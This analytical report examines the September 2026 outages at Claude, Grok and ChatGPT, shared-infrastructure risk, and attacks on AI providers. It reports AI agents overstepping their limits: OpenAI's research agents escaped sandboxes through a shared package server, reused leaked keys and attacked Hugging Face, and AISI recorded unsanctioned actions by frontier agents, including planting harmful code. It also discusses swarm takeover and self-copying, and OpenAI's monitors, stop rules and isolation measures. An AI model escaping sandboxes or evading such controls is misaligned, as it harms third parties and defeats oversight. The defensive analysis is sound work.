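Some reports blamed Azure's East US region, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no entry for that region in Microsoft's official history of Azure incidents. The latest entry concerned a different region on 23 July. A supplier's network failure disrupted OpenAI for nearly seven hours that day, and the entry may describe the same event.

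Amazon and Google reported no cloud outages on 3 September. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally, according to *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. These statements make a broad cloud failure unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller fault that affected only a few large customers, because cloud companies may not disclose such faults publicly.

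Of the three companies, only SpaceXAI named a location, Memphis. It apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", and Elon Musk said the company was acting to prevent a repeat. Neither the company nor Musk said what had gone wrong there or which partners it had affected. Anthropic said it had found the cause and deployed a fix, but declined to comment to WIRED. OpenAI did not explain what caused its routing error.

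Anthropic has been more open about the role of suppliers on other occasions. On 28 August, it attributed problems with two of its agents to an "upstream cloud provider", Notebookcheck reports. It did not mention suppliers on 3 September, perhaps because the fault was its own. A contract could also have restricted what it said, or it could have been reluctant to criticise a cloud provider that is also a competitor.

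### Anthropic's lease in Memphis

Anthropic had become one of SpaceX's compute partners four months earlier, in May 2026, when it was struggling to meet demand and agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. The site gave it more than 300 megawatts of power and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. By those figures, Anthropic was renting about a third of the chips that Epoch AI estimates SpaceX has in Memphis.

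The agreement also gives Anthropic access to a second site, with capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", according to SpaceX's IPO filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). After lower payments in the first two months, May and June, Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Weinberg and Wayt, in *The 7 Biggest Reveals in SpaceX's IPO Filing*, put the total at about $40 billion.

Many accounts of the outage mention only Colossus 1, but if Anthropic rents all of that data centre, a fault confined to it would not obviously stop Grok. Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles from SpaceX's two other campuses, and The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that slow connections between them were one reason SpaceX rented it out. A shared cause of both failures would more likely be a fault at Colossus II, where both companies could have been running their models, or in a power or network system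 that serves several sites. SpaceXAI's statement refers only to "our Memphis compute center", which could mean any of these sites.

Several facts fit a common cause. Claude and Grok began to fail within seven minutes of each other. SpaceXAI said that partners had been affected, and Anthropic was its best-known partner. Google had also agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, but according to 卜's *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, those payments were due to start only in October. Google is therefore less likely to have been one of the affected partners.

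Claude and Grok could still have failed because of a shared fault even though Claude recovered 49 minutes earlier, because Anthropic had other places to run its models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* lists agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the data-centre company Fluidstack. Anthropic could have restored Claude by moving its work elsewhere, while SpaceXAI still had to repair the Memphis data centre.

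The loss of one site could also explain why Claude's outage was partial but reached so many products. Suppose a provider can handle 100 requests a second, 30 of them at one site, and customers are sending 80. If that site fails, the other sites can handle only 70, so at least 10 requests a second must fail or wait, even without retries. Those failures can appear in every product that shares those machines. If customers had been sending only 60 requests a second, they might not have noticed the loss.

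A smaller incident could complicate this explanation. Notebookcheck lists a failure of Claude Sonnet 5, another of Anthropic's models, from 5:37 to 5:56 a.m., well before Grok's trouble began. WIRED reports a brief Sonnet 5 problem shortly after 9 a.m. These may be two different events, or one of the publications may have the time wrong. If Claude was already failing at 5:37, Anthropic may have had a problem of its own that morning.

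It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that the problems with Claude and Grok had a common cause. Anthropic could settle the question by saying whether its infrastructure issue was in Memphis.

The lease exposes Anthropic to SpaceX's decisions as well as its faults. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, and Musk has said of the capacity, "we might need it back at some point". At full price the lease costs $15 billion a year. By comparison, Anthropic's agreement to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years averages $10 billion a year, though such spending often starts low and grows. Anthropic has several suppliers, but the Memphis capacity is too large to replace quickly.

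### Did users of Claude and Grok overload ChatGPT?

OpenAI's account and the available figures weaken the theory, suggested by some people on X, that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. The theory does fit the order of events, because ChatGPT failed last, and ITPro treated it as a possibility.

OpenAI says a routing error began at 7:43 a.m. and that it had a fix in place by 8:17. Claude took another hour to recover, and Grok took nearly two. If users displaced from those services had caused ChatGPT's failure, they should have kept overloading it after the routing was fixed. OpenAI did not publish a cause for the second period of errors, so displaced users might have caused that one.

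Claude and Grok also seem to have too few users to have added much traffic to ChatGPT, even if all of them had switched. Downdetector's reports for the two services peaked at about 2,600 combined, roughly 7% of the peak for ChatGPT, though such reports are a crude guide to how many people use each service.

A program set up to switch automatically from Claude to an OpenAI model normally calls OpenAI's API, so a wave of switching agents should have strained the API first. The incident record instead lists components of ChatGPT and Codex.

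Both explanations could still be partly right. In July, another routing mistake by OpenAI sent too many people to too few machines, so extra visitors could have made a similar error worse in September. OpenAI has not published the traffic figures that would show whether this happened.

AI services with no suppliers in common can still fail together because they share customers. When one service fails, its users may move to another and overwhelm it, which is more likely if they leave a large service for a small one. If 10% of a large service's users move to a rival one-tenth its size, the rival's traffic doubles. Such a shift could have happened on 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT failed for nearly three hours and Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, had shorter outages the same morning. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported fears of a wider infrastructure problem, but the published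 times fit either explanation.

### How much difference a shared site makes

A company that depends on AI may pay for a second provider so it can keep working when the first fails. How much this helps depends on how often both fail at once.

Suppose two rival services are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%, which is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that half of each service's downtime comes from a site they share. That site takes both down 0.5% of the time. Their remaining, independent failures overlap only about 0.0025% of the time, so both services are down at once for about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year.

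If two services are each down for a fraction *d* of the time, and a fraction *s* of that downtime comes from a shared cause, both are down at the same time for a fraction of roughly *sd* + (1 − *s*)²*d*². The table applies this formula to services that are each down 1% of the time.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Time both are down | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
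| 1% | 0.02% | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9 hours 28 minutes |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 hours |

If just 1% of each service's downtime has a common cause, both are down at once for almost twice as long as if they failed independently. If half does, adding a second provider only halves the customer's downtime, whereas an independent one would cut it a hundredfold. A third provider at the same site would then add almost nothing, but one with separate suppliers would cut the time without any service to about 26 minutes a year.

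Customers rarely know the value of *s*, because a provider may use several clouds, move work between them every hour and keep its contracts secret. The Memphis lease is unusual because SpaceX had to describe it to investors. Even so, the public doesn't know how much of Claude runs on SpaceX's machines at a given time.

### Could the September overlap have been chance?

The companies' published reliability figures allow a rough test of whether their services fail independently. On 4 September, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had been available 99.64% of the time over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for Claude's website. Notebookcheck converts these figures to about 467 and 778 minutes of downtime. If the failures were independent, both services would be down at the same time for less than three minutes in 90 days, on average. On 3 September alone, both were down at the same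 time for at least 34 minutes.

That comparison makes a coincidence look less likely than it is, because downtime comes in blocks, and outages that coincide usually overlap for much longer than three minutes. If each service had eight outages at random times over 90 days, lasting about an hour each for ChatGPT and a little over an hour and a half for Claude, the chance of at least one overlap would be roughly 8%. That is about one overlap every three years for this pair, and coincidences would be more frequent among all the possible pairs of large providers.

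The Claude and Grok outages, by contrast, started almost together. If each service had eight outages at random times over 90 days, the chance of any Claude outage starting within seven minutes of any Grok outage would be about 0.7%.

Outages are more common when traffic is high or engineers are making changes, and American companies tend to share those hours. If all the outages fell within the same third of the day, both probabilities would be about three times as high. The near-simultaneous start would still happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so it is better evidence of a common cause than three services being down at once. ChatGPT started to fail 73 minutes after Grok and has its own explanation, so its outage is easier to attribute to chance.

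The reliability figures are imprecise. OpenAI's page listed Codex at 100% availability for the 90 days, although OpenAI had recorded errors in four Codex components the day before. The company averages availability across customers and models, so a failure that stops some people's work may barely change the total. Incident counts, however, can exaggerate disruption because they include minor problems. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, and at that frequency two providers will often have some minor problem on the same day.

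### Why a shared supplier matters to an attacker

None of the companies has suggested that an attack caused the September outages. They are still relevant to the threat from agents because they show how much damage a failure at a supplier could do.

The calculation above assumes that faults occur at random, but an attacker chooses a target. To disrupt two providers with separate suppliers, an attacker has to get through two sets of defences. If both providers rely on the same site, network or software, one successful attack may be enough. A shared supplier can therefore matter more than any single model company. Gambacorta and Shreeti warn that centralised infrastructure attracts cyberattacks for this reason, and that the effects could spread across industries.

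Companies that share no physical infrastructure can still share a point of failure if they use the same software. In July, OpenAI's test agents took over a package server that ran JFrog's software. Other companies use that software too, so a flaw in it could expose several of them until each had installed a fix.

However, there is a case for concentration, because a large cloud company can afford better security staff and more spare capacity than a small one. Twelve AI platforms disclosed security incidents in or shortly after October 2026, and many were much smaller than the three big clouds. Relying on a few large suppliers may make break-ins and other failures rarer than spreading work across small ones, but each failure may be more serious and affect more people. The published evidence isn't good enough to say which arrangement would cause less harm overall.

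The harm from an outage also depends on how much working capacity the provider has left. If the Memphis outage did reach Claude, Anthropic lost only part of its service, for less than three hours. Grok failed more completely and for longer, and no outside supplier publicly took over its work. An attacker who disabled one site would do the most damage when demand was high and the provider's other sites were nearly full.

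Memphis may have become a more important target since September. Google's lease was due to begin in October, which would give three of the four largest American AI services some capacity with the same landlord. Google was the only one of the four that reported no outage on 3 September. It has not disclosed what it runs in Memphis, so it is unclear how a similar failure would affect it now.

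## Who would want to do this, and how bad could it be?

Criminals who live off stolen model access have reason not to attack the company running the model, because their agents would stop working if it went down, and the company can close the account behind an attack. These facts do much less to limit the threat from a saboteur who wants an outage, an attacker who runs a model elsewhere, or a group of agents that overload a service by accident.

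### Does the threat limit itself?

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, compares a swarm of AI agents with a botnet. A botnet costs its owner little because it runs on hijacked devices, but a swarm needs models and the computing power to run them. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Lee as calling this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can monitor the agents and cut them off, while attackers who use open-weight models have to pay for the computing.

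A provider can cut off agents it knows about. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack and locked away their parameters. Although it was searching its own computers for its own models, OpenAI missed a version that was still in light use, which it found later and shut down on 29 July. Hijacked agents would be harder to stop, because they would work through many honest customers' accounts, and closing those accounts would cut off the customers too.

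Lee's point about cost is also incomplete. Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen attackers switch to open-weight models after Claude's safeguards stopped them. These attackers no longer depend on the provider, but they still have to pay for computing unless they use stolen access, in which case a victim pays. An attacker could also avoid depending on the target company by using agents that run on another provider's models.

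The prospect of losing access deters only people who want to keep it. A criminal reseller loses a business if the provider goes down, but a saboteur whose goal was the outage no longer needs access.

Agents can also damage something they rely on without weighing the loss. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages through the package server when their combined traffic made it unavailable. Each agent added only a small part of the load, so one agent holding back would have done little for the server, and it might have slowed that agent's own task. Economists call this problem the tragedy of the commons. The parallel with a model provider is imperfect because the server did not run the agents' models.

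*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes METR's finding that individual agents ran experiments that endangered their own test scores because the results might help the group. An agent with that tendency might accept losing its own access to an AI provider if other agents could keep working.

*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes opposing views on whether agents could escape their provider altogether. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, thinks agents could move to rented or hacked computers, where the original provider could not switch them off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls a model spreading itself around the world "completely unrealistic" for now, because the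 best models need huge data centres and few places could host them. He would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems.

The objection is strongest for the leading closed models, because an agent would first have to steal their parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a single powerful server can run one copy of even a large one, although a swarm of thousands needs far more hardware. The agent that Symantec caught in its decoy was already looking for other people's models to use, but its operators had told it to do so.

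### What each attacker would gain

AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but it will let them attack faster and on a larger scale, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). Past cyberattacks are therefore a reasonable guide to who might attack an AI provider. Most of these groups have a reason to keep providers running.

| Who | Reason to keep a provider running | Reason to disable it |
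|---|---|---|
| Criminals | They use or resell its models | To extort money |
| States | Their hackers and companies use its models | To hurt an opponent in a conflict |
| Commercial rivals | They may copy its models or share its suppliers | To win its customers |
| Agents pursuing a task | They need a model to finish the task | Usually none, but they may do it by accident |

Criminals have the best-documented interest in AI providers, and most of that interest depends on the models working. Extortion is the main exception. Sabin reports that hackers already use agents to extort companies, but names no model provider among the victims. Someone with a grudge can also pay others to carry out an attack. US prosecutors allege that the group that claimed the 2023 attack on ChatGPT sold its services.

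Hostile governments are now behind most of the UK's nationally significant cyber incidents, which occur about four times a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). States have started to use AI in such attacks. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies, and it thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). More recently, the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, a program for running hacking agents. Martin writes that Artex was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission.

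These cases show that states are willing to use AI for hacking, but the hackers in the 2025 case needed Anthropic's service to keep working. During a conflict, a government might value disrupting the service more than using it. No public evidence shows that any government has used agents to try to disable a model provider.

There is even less evidence that commercial rivals would attack a provider. The companies accused of copying Claude needed it to keep answering, and no public case shows a competitor using agents to cause an outage. A company that tried would risk prosecution, and it might take down its own service if it shared a data centre with its target.

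Agents pursuing a task can do harm even when harm is not their goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the July attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Carreira thought it was exploring what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during its own hacking tests, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The worst was an attempt to add harmful code to open-source software. AISI knows of no resulting harm. Franzen also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May, and that researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages.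 AI companies install open-source software too, so an agent that isn't targeting a provider could still harm one.

Some specialists think that talk of rogue agents obscures OpenAI's responsibility. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that OpenAI's agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at the security company SentinelOne and sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence. AISI said in a statement quoted by UKTN (2026) that harm can come from capable agents with privileged access inside a research organisation, as well as from people who misuse public models.

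### How far the experts disagree

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within 6–12 months. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and urged developers to improve their models more slowly. Franzen reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. The forecast period runs to September 2027, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong.

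OpenAI warns more narrowly in its technical report that attackers may adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives". For this to happen, criminals or states would only need to copy the kind of coordination that OpenAI's agents showed in July, without agents controlling the whole internet.

Amodei's critics question whether July's events point to a takeover. Sabin notes that OpenAI had turned off its safety filters for the test. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers a complete takeover nearly impossible because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, calls a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and objects that people can make such predictions without having to show how the events would happen.

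Dhamani's argument is less reassuring about AI providers than about the internet as a whole, because AI services depend on a small number of clouds and shared software products and so have less of the variety that would protect the wider internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. Thickstun's point about scarce computing power applies whether the target is AI providers or the wider internet.

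During the autumn, evidence from real attacks moved towards the pessimists' view but stayed far short of Amodei's forecast. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, NCSC head Richard Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 24 November, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

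The NCSC judged that these attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and that nearly all were preventable. It also noted that the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Martin reports that the agents were also "noisy", meaning their activity was easy to detect, but that the agency warned future tools might be stealthier.

A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned more urgently that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC's two assessments are compatible, because the November one described attacks that people had actually carried out, often with cheap models, and the December one described what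 the strongest models could do in a test. How long real attacks lag behind the test results depends on how soon attackers can use models of similar strength.

OpenAI's experience partly supports the NCSC's confidence in good practice. The package-server flaws that its agents used had no fix yet, but the shared login and the decision to continue the test after an alert were avoidable. Better routine security might have contained the agents.

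### What separates an outage from a catastrophe

The outages at AI providers in 2026 ended within hours. OpenAI's outage on 23 July lasted nearly seven hours, and the three services that failed on 3 September were all back within four hours. Customers lose work in outages this short, but most can catch up. A longer outage would do more damage, and how much more would depend largely on what people could still do by hand.

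Suppose a hospital department has 100 scans to check each hour. Its staff can check 120 an hour with AI, so they normally keep up. If the AI service fails, they have to check scans by hand, and a backlog builds up until the service returns. The backlog then shrinks by 20 scans an hour. The table compares a department that can check 60 scans an hour by hand with one that can check 20.

| Scans checked by hand per hour | Backlog after 3 hours | Time to clear it | Backlog after 3 days | Time to clear it |
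|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 6 hours | 2,880 | 6 days |
| 20 | 240 | 12 hours | 5,760 | 12 days |

The harm may not grow as steadily as the backlog. If staff have enough capacity to find the urgent cases, they can scan a patient with bleeding in the brain first and let one with a broken wrist wait six hours. After several days, some of the cases that could wait at first will have become urgent.

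Manual fallbacks can also disappear gradually. A hospital that hires fewer specialists because it has AI may move from the first row of the table to the second, and discover this only when the service fails. A backup system doesn't help if it uses the same provider, or a rival that runs in the same data centre. This is one reason the number of services that fail together matters as much as how long they are down.

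The harm from losing an AI service also depends on what it is used for. A student can put off an essay, but a bank that loses its fraud checks has to delay payments or let them through unchecked. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance for the G20, is among the officials who have voiced concern about frontier AI and cyberattacks, according to Martin. The risk in defence is particularly hard to judge, because armed forces rarely disclose which operations rely on a commercial model or what they would do without it.

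The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 shows how far one supplier's mistake can spread. A faulty update from the security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies, news outlets and government offices around the world, according to Ortutay. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but full recovery took days because staff had to repair many of the affected computers by hand. A model provider's failure could spread as far only if essential services depended on its models as directly as they depended on those computers.

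Many official warnings are about a different danger, that agents will attack essential services directly. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. Ortutay notes that hospitals, schools and water systems are especially exposed because they can take years to update their software and build defences. An outage at an AI provider would make such attacks more dangerous if the defenders relied on that provider's models.

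### When defenders lose their AI tools

The providers' services were running when Hugging Face's team asked commercial models to help analyse the July attack, but the models refused. A likely reason is that an attacker's commands look much the same to a safety filter whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. The team turned instead to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

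Losing AI help altogether would have slowed the investigation. A single analyst spending one minute on each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attackers' log would have needed about 293 hours to read it, or more than seven working weeks. With AI, Hugging Face published its first findings three days after locking out the agents.

Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers don't face a provider's refusals or outages. According to Martin, Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon does not consider autonomous defensive systems mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

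The NCSC wants that to change. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain break-ins as they happen. If most organisations ran their blue agents on models from a few companies, an attacker who disabled one of those companies would weaken many organisations' defences at once. Even a short outage could then be serious. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, and an outage as long as OpenAI's on 23 July would have lasted more than half that time.

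For now, this danger is limited because defensive agents are immature and organisations have not yet adopted them for protection. Organisations will depend on them more if human staff cannot keep pace with attacks.

### The outages of November 2026

Faster attacks also put pressure on organisations to install software fixes quickly. The NCSC now wants them installed within hours, according to KBY Technologies. But a rushed fix can cause an outage, which makes it harder to tell whether an attack has taken place.

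Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage. An AI attack had been an obvious suspicion because AI agents had carried out a series of break-ins that summer.

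A cluster of outages is weak evidence of a common cause unless technical findings also point to one, because five prominent outages in a week may be less surprising than they seem. Suppose 200 organisations are well known enough for an outage to make the news, and each has one such outage a year at a random time. Five or more would then occur in about a third of weeks. With 100 such organisations, that would happen in about 5% of weeks. The estimate depends heavily on how many organisations one counts, and it ignores how severe each outage was.

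AI played an indirect part in at least one of the November failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

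## What can providers do to protect themselves?

A provider can check who is sending a request, limit how much computing the request uses, restrict what agents can reach, watch what they do and stop them. Most of these measures slow honest customers down or cost them money. Much of the public evidence about the measures comes from OpenAI, which strengthened its defences after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI ran most of the tests of those defences itself.

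### Checks on accounts and keys

The provider can reject a request before a model processes it. Checks on a new account may cover the customer's identity and payment details. For an existing account, the provider can compare a key's current use with its normal pattern. If a company's key normally makes 2,000 calls a day, a thief making 17 calls a second, as in the Jet Night case, would reach that number in about two minutes. The provider could then suspend the key before the bill grew large. But a successful product launch can cause a similar jump in calls, and a suspension would then cut off an honest customer when it is busiest.

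Providers can reduce that drawback by matching their response to the level of risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents the safety testing of Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more closely, make the model refuse a wider range of its requests, or suspend it. Security specialists who want to use the model's more sensitive hacking abilities must apply for access or verify their identity. Checks like these mainly reduce harm from attackers who run their own agents on bought or stolen access.

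Some accounts belong to businesses that serve thousands of people. OpenAI lets such a business attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive user without cutting off everyone else.

### Limits by cost

Some requests take far more computation than others, so token limits match a provider's load more closely than limits on the number of requests. The provider can't know in advance how long an answer will be, but it can reserve enough of the customer's token allowance for the longest permitted answer, then return whatever the model doesn't use.

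For example, a provider might charge one credit for each input token and five for each output token. For a request with 2,000 input tokens and a limit of 20,000 output tokens, the provider would reserve 102,000 credits. If the answer used only 1,000 tokens, the request would cost 7,000 credits and the provider would return the other 95,000. Until then, the reservation could delay the customer's other requests.

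The application that runs the agent can set limits too. The control software built by Zhang, Xia and colleagues limits the size of each prompt, how fast prompts grow, how many further calls a tool's results can trigger, and total spending. A provider that makes its own agent software, as OpenAI does with Codex, could include similar limits.

Such limits protect against runaway agents and large bills, but they can also stop a long, legitimate job before it finishes. How the software shortens an agent's history can greatly affect whether it succeeds. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, agents succeeded twice when the software deleted those results, but when it compressed them, agents succeeded 10 times with one provider's model and 11 with another's.

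### Turning away work that can wait

If demand still exceeds capacity, the provider has to reject some requests, but it can choose which ones. Suppose it can handle 100 requests a second and 130 arrive, of which 80 are urgent and 50 can wait. Rejecting 30 at random would turn away about 18 urgent requests. Rejecting only requests that can wait would let all the urgent ones through.

The provider needs customers to say which requests can wait, but many would mark everything as urgent if it were free. Charging less for work that can wait gives them a reason to label it accurately. The delay then falls on customers who accepted it in return for a discount, such as a company that processes documents overnight. Their software also needs a limit on retries (a retry budget), so that it doesn't immediately resend the requests the provider rejects.

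Providers waste less computing by refusing new agent tasks than by interrupting tasks that are nearly complete. In the hypothetical coding task described earlier, the agent has sent about a million input tokens by its 30th call. If the provider rejects the next call and the agent starts again, most of the computing used to process those tokens is wasted.

### Separating customers and research systems

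A provider can divide its machines into groups and assign each customer to one group. With ten equal groups, a customer who overloads one affects about a tenth of the service instead of all of it. But each group needs its own spare capacity, and if the provider never moves work between groups, some customers may wait while machines elsewhere are idle. The extra machines lead to higher prices or tighter limits for customers.

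Separating research systems from customers' services limits how far a break-in can spread. Research systems also need to be separated from one another. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes through a package server that many research jobs shared. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it has removed potentially vulnerable shared services.

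Researchers bear most of the burden of this kind of separation. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before allowing that work to resume, which delayed research.

### Credentials that expire

A credential stolen at a random point in its life gives the thief, on average, six months' access if it's valid for a year and 30 minutes if it's valid for an hour. Narrow permissions limit what the thief can do in that time. For instance, an agent that only needs to download packages should have a credential that can't create accounts or change the server's settings.

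Replacing old credentials would have blocked one route agents used in the July incident, when they reused keys that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server. OpenAI says it has since reduced "standing privileges", which are permissions an account keeps even when it isn't using them.

Short-lived credentials add a point of failure for honest users, because their software must keep requesting new ones. If the service that issues them fails, legitimate work stops. Narrow permissions can also delay a task that unexpectedly needs wider access.

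### Monitoring agents while they work

OpenAI monitors its own research in several stages. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. Using the investigators only on suspicious cases saves computing, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring still adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

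A single monitoring stage would produce too many false alarms, because harmful behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of a million tasks are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless tasks. There would be about 1,000 false alarms, and only 8% of all alarms would be real. If a second check dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps all the real ones, about 50 false alarms remain, and nearly two-thirds of the remaining alarms are real.

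OpenAI made a similar monitor available to customers when it released Astra. The monitor looks for actions outside the user's instructions, so it can catch both hijacked agents and agents that overstep on their own. OpenAI warns that it may miss some misbehaviour and that harm can occur before it intervenes.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that honest customers will sometimes find their work slowed, paused or stopped, and that this can happen even to long tasks unrelated to security. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the agent's action and let it continue, but a flagged task that runs through the API ends. This is a bigger problem for a developer whose agent works unattended.

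### Stopping a group of agents

Stopping one agent has little effect if hundreds of others share its findings. OpenAI is developing a tool that would find all runs of a particular type of agent, task or test and stop them all at once. Staff could then contain a group of agents without shutting down unrelated research.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, the pause would have been due about five hours before staff began stopping the tests, and more than two hours before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

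OpenAI accepts that the rule will sometimes stop harmless research. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, which would be faster but would leave no time for a person to catch a false alarm. If a provider did the same with customers' agents, a mistaken shutdown of one type of agent could interrupt many businesses at once.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI paused reward-based training of its latest planned products for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and it delayed its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI's technical report lists many repairs as "changes made", but some were unfinished. The table separates completed changes from continuing work, based on what OpenAI had published by early September.

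| Area | In place | Promised or under way |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Controls that bar high-risk research from direct or indirect internet access, apart from a restricted web cache | Limiting research systems more widely to approved destinations |
| Isolation | A requirement to run high-risk code in virtual computers behind two separate network barriers | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services those computers can still reach |
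| Monitoring | Review of reasoning and actions when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reward-based training or tests | Covering all work in which models use tools, and adding sensors and decoys |
| Training | Behaviour tests that Astra models must pass before wider use inside OpenAI | More training to stop safely and distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Incident response | Round-the-clock alerts and the 30-minute rule | Clearer authority to stop or restart work, and tools to stop whole groups of agents |

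The ban on indirect internet access addresses the main route agents used in July, which went through the package server. OpenAI has removed that server from the research environment where the agents ran.

### Why OpenAI wants several independent controls

OpenAI argues that no single control is fully reliable, because agents can find unknown flaws and people can accidentally introduce new ones. It recommends overlapping controls to prevent, detect and limit each kind of harm. Overlapping controls add less protection if they fail in the same cases.

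Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, the first safeguard lets 100 through. If the second works independently, it catches 90 of those, so 10 requests, or 1% of the total, get past both. If both safeguards miss the same cases, all 100 get through and the second adds nothing. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 50 get through.

Two safeguards are more likely to fail together if they use the same model, software or credentials. OpenAI therefore puts its two network barriers in different places, one around each sandbox and the other in the surrounding group of computers. To prevent biological misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and separately trains the classifiers that check its conversations, so that their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

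Independent safeguards block more legitimate requests than overlapping ones. Two safeguards that each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests will together block almost 2% if their mistakes are independent, but only 1% if they block the same requests. The 1% estimate for missed attacks assumes that harmful requests arrive at random. An attacker who kept trying different requests could succeed more often.

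### Tests of OpenAI's product safeguards

The instructions and tools that OpenAI gives its products seem to make a model much less likely to attack systems outside its task. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model did this while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the product instructions and tools cut the rate more than 100-fold compared with the simpler instructions that OpenAI uses for research models.

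OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI also says only that the rate "can" fall by this much. If 5,000 of 10,000 agents would otherwise attack outside systems, about 50 still would after a reduction of that size. So few agents might find it harder to collaborate, but in July a single agent's upload exposed some of Hugging Face's credentials.

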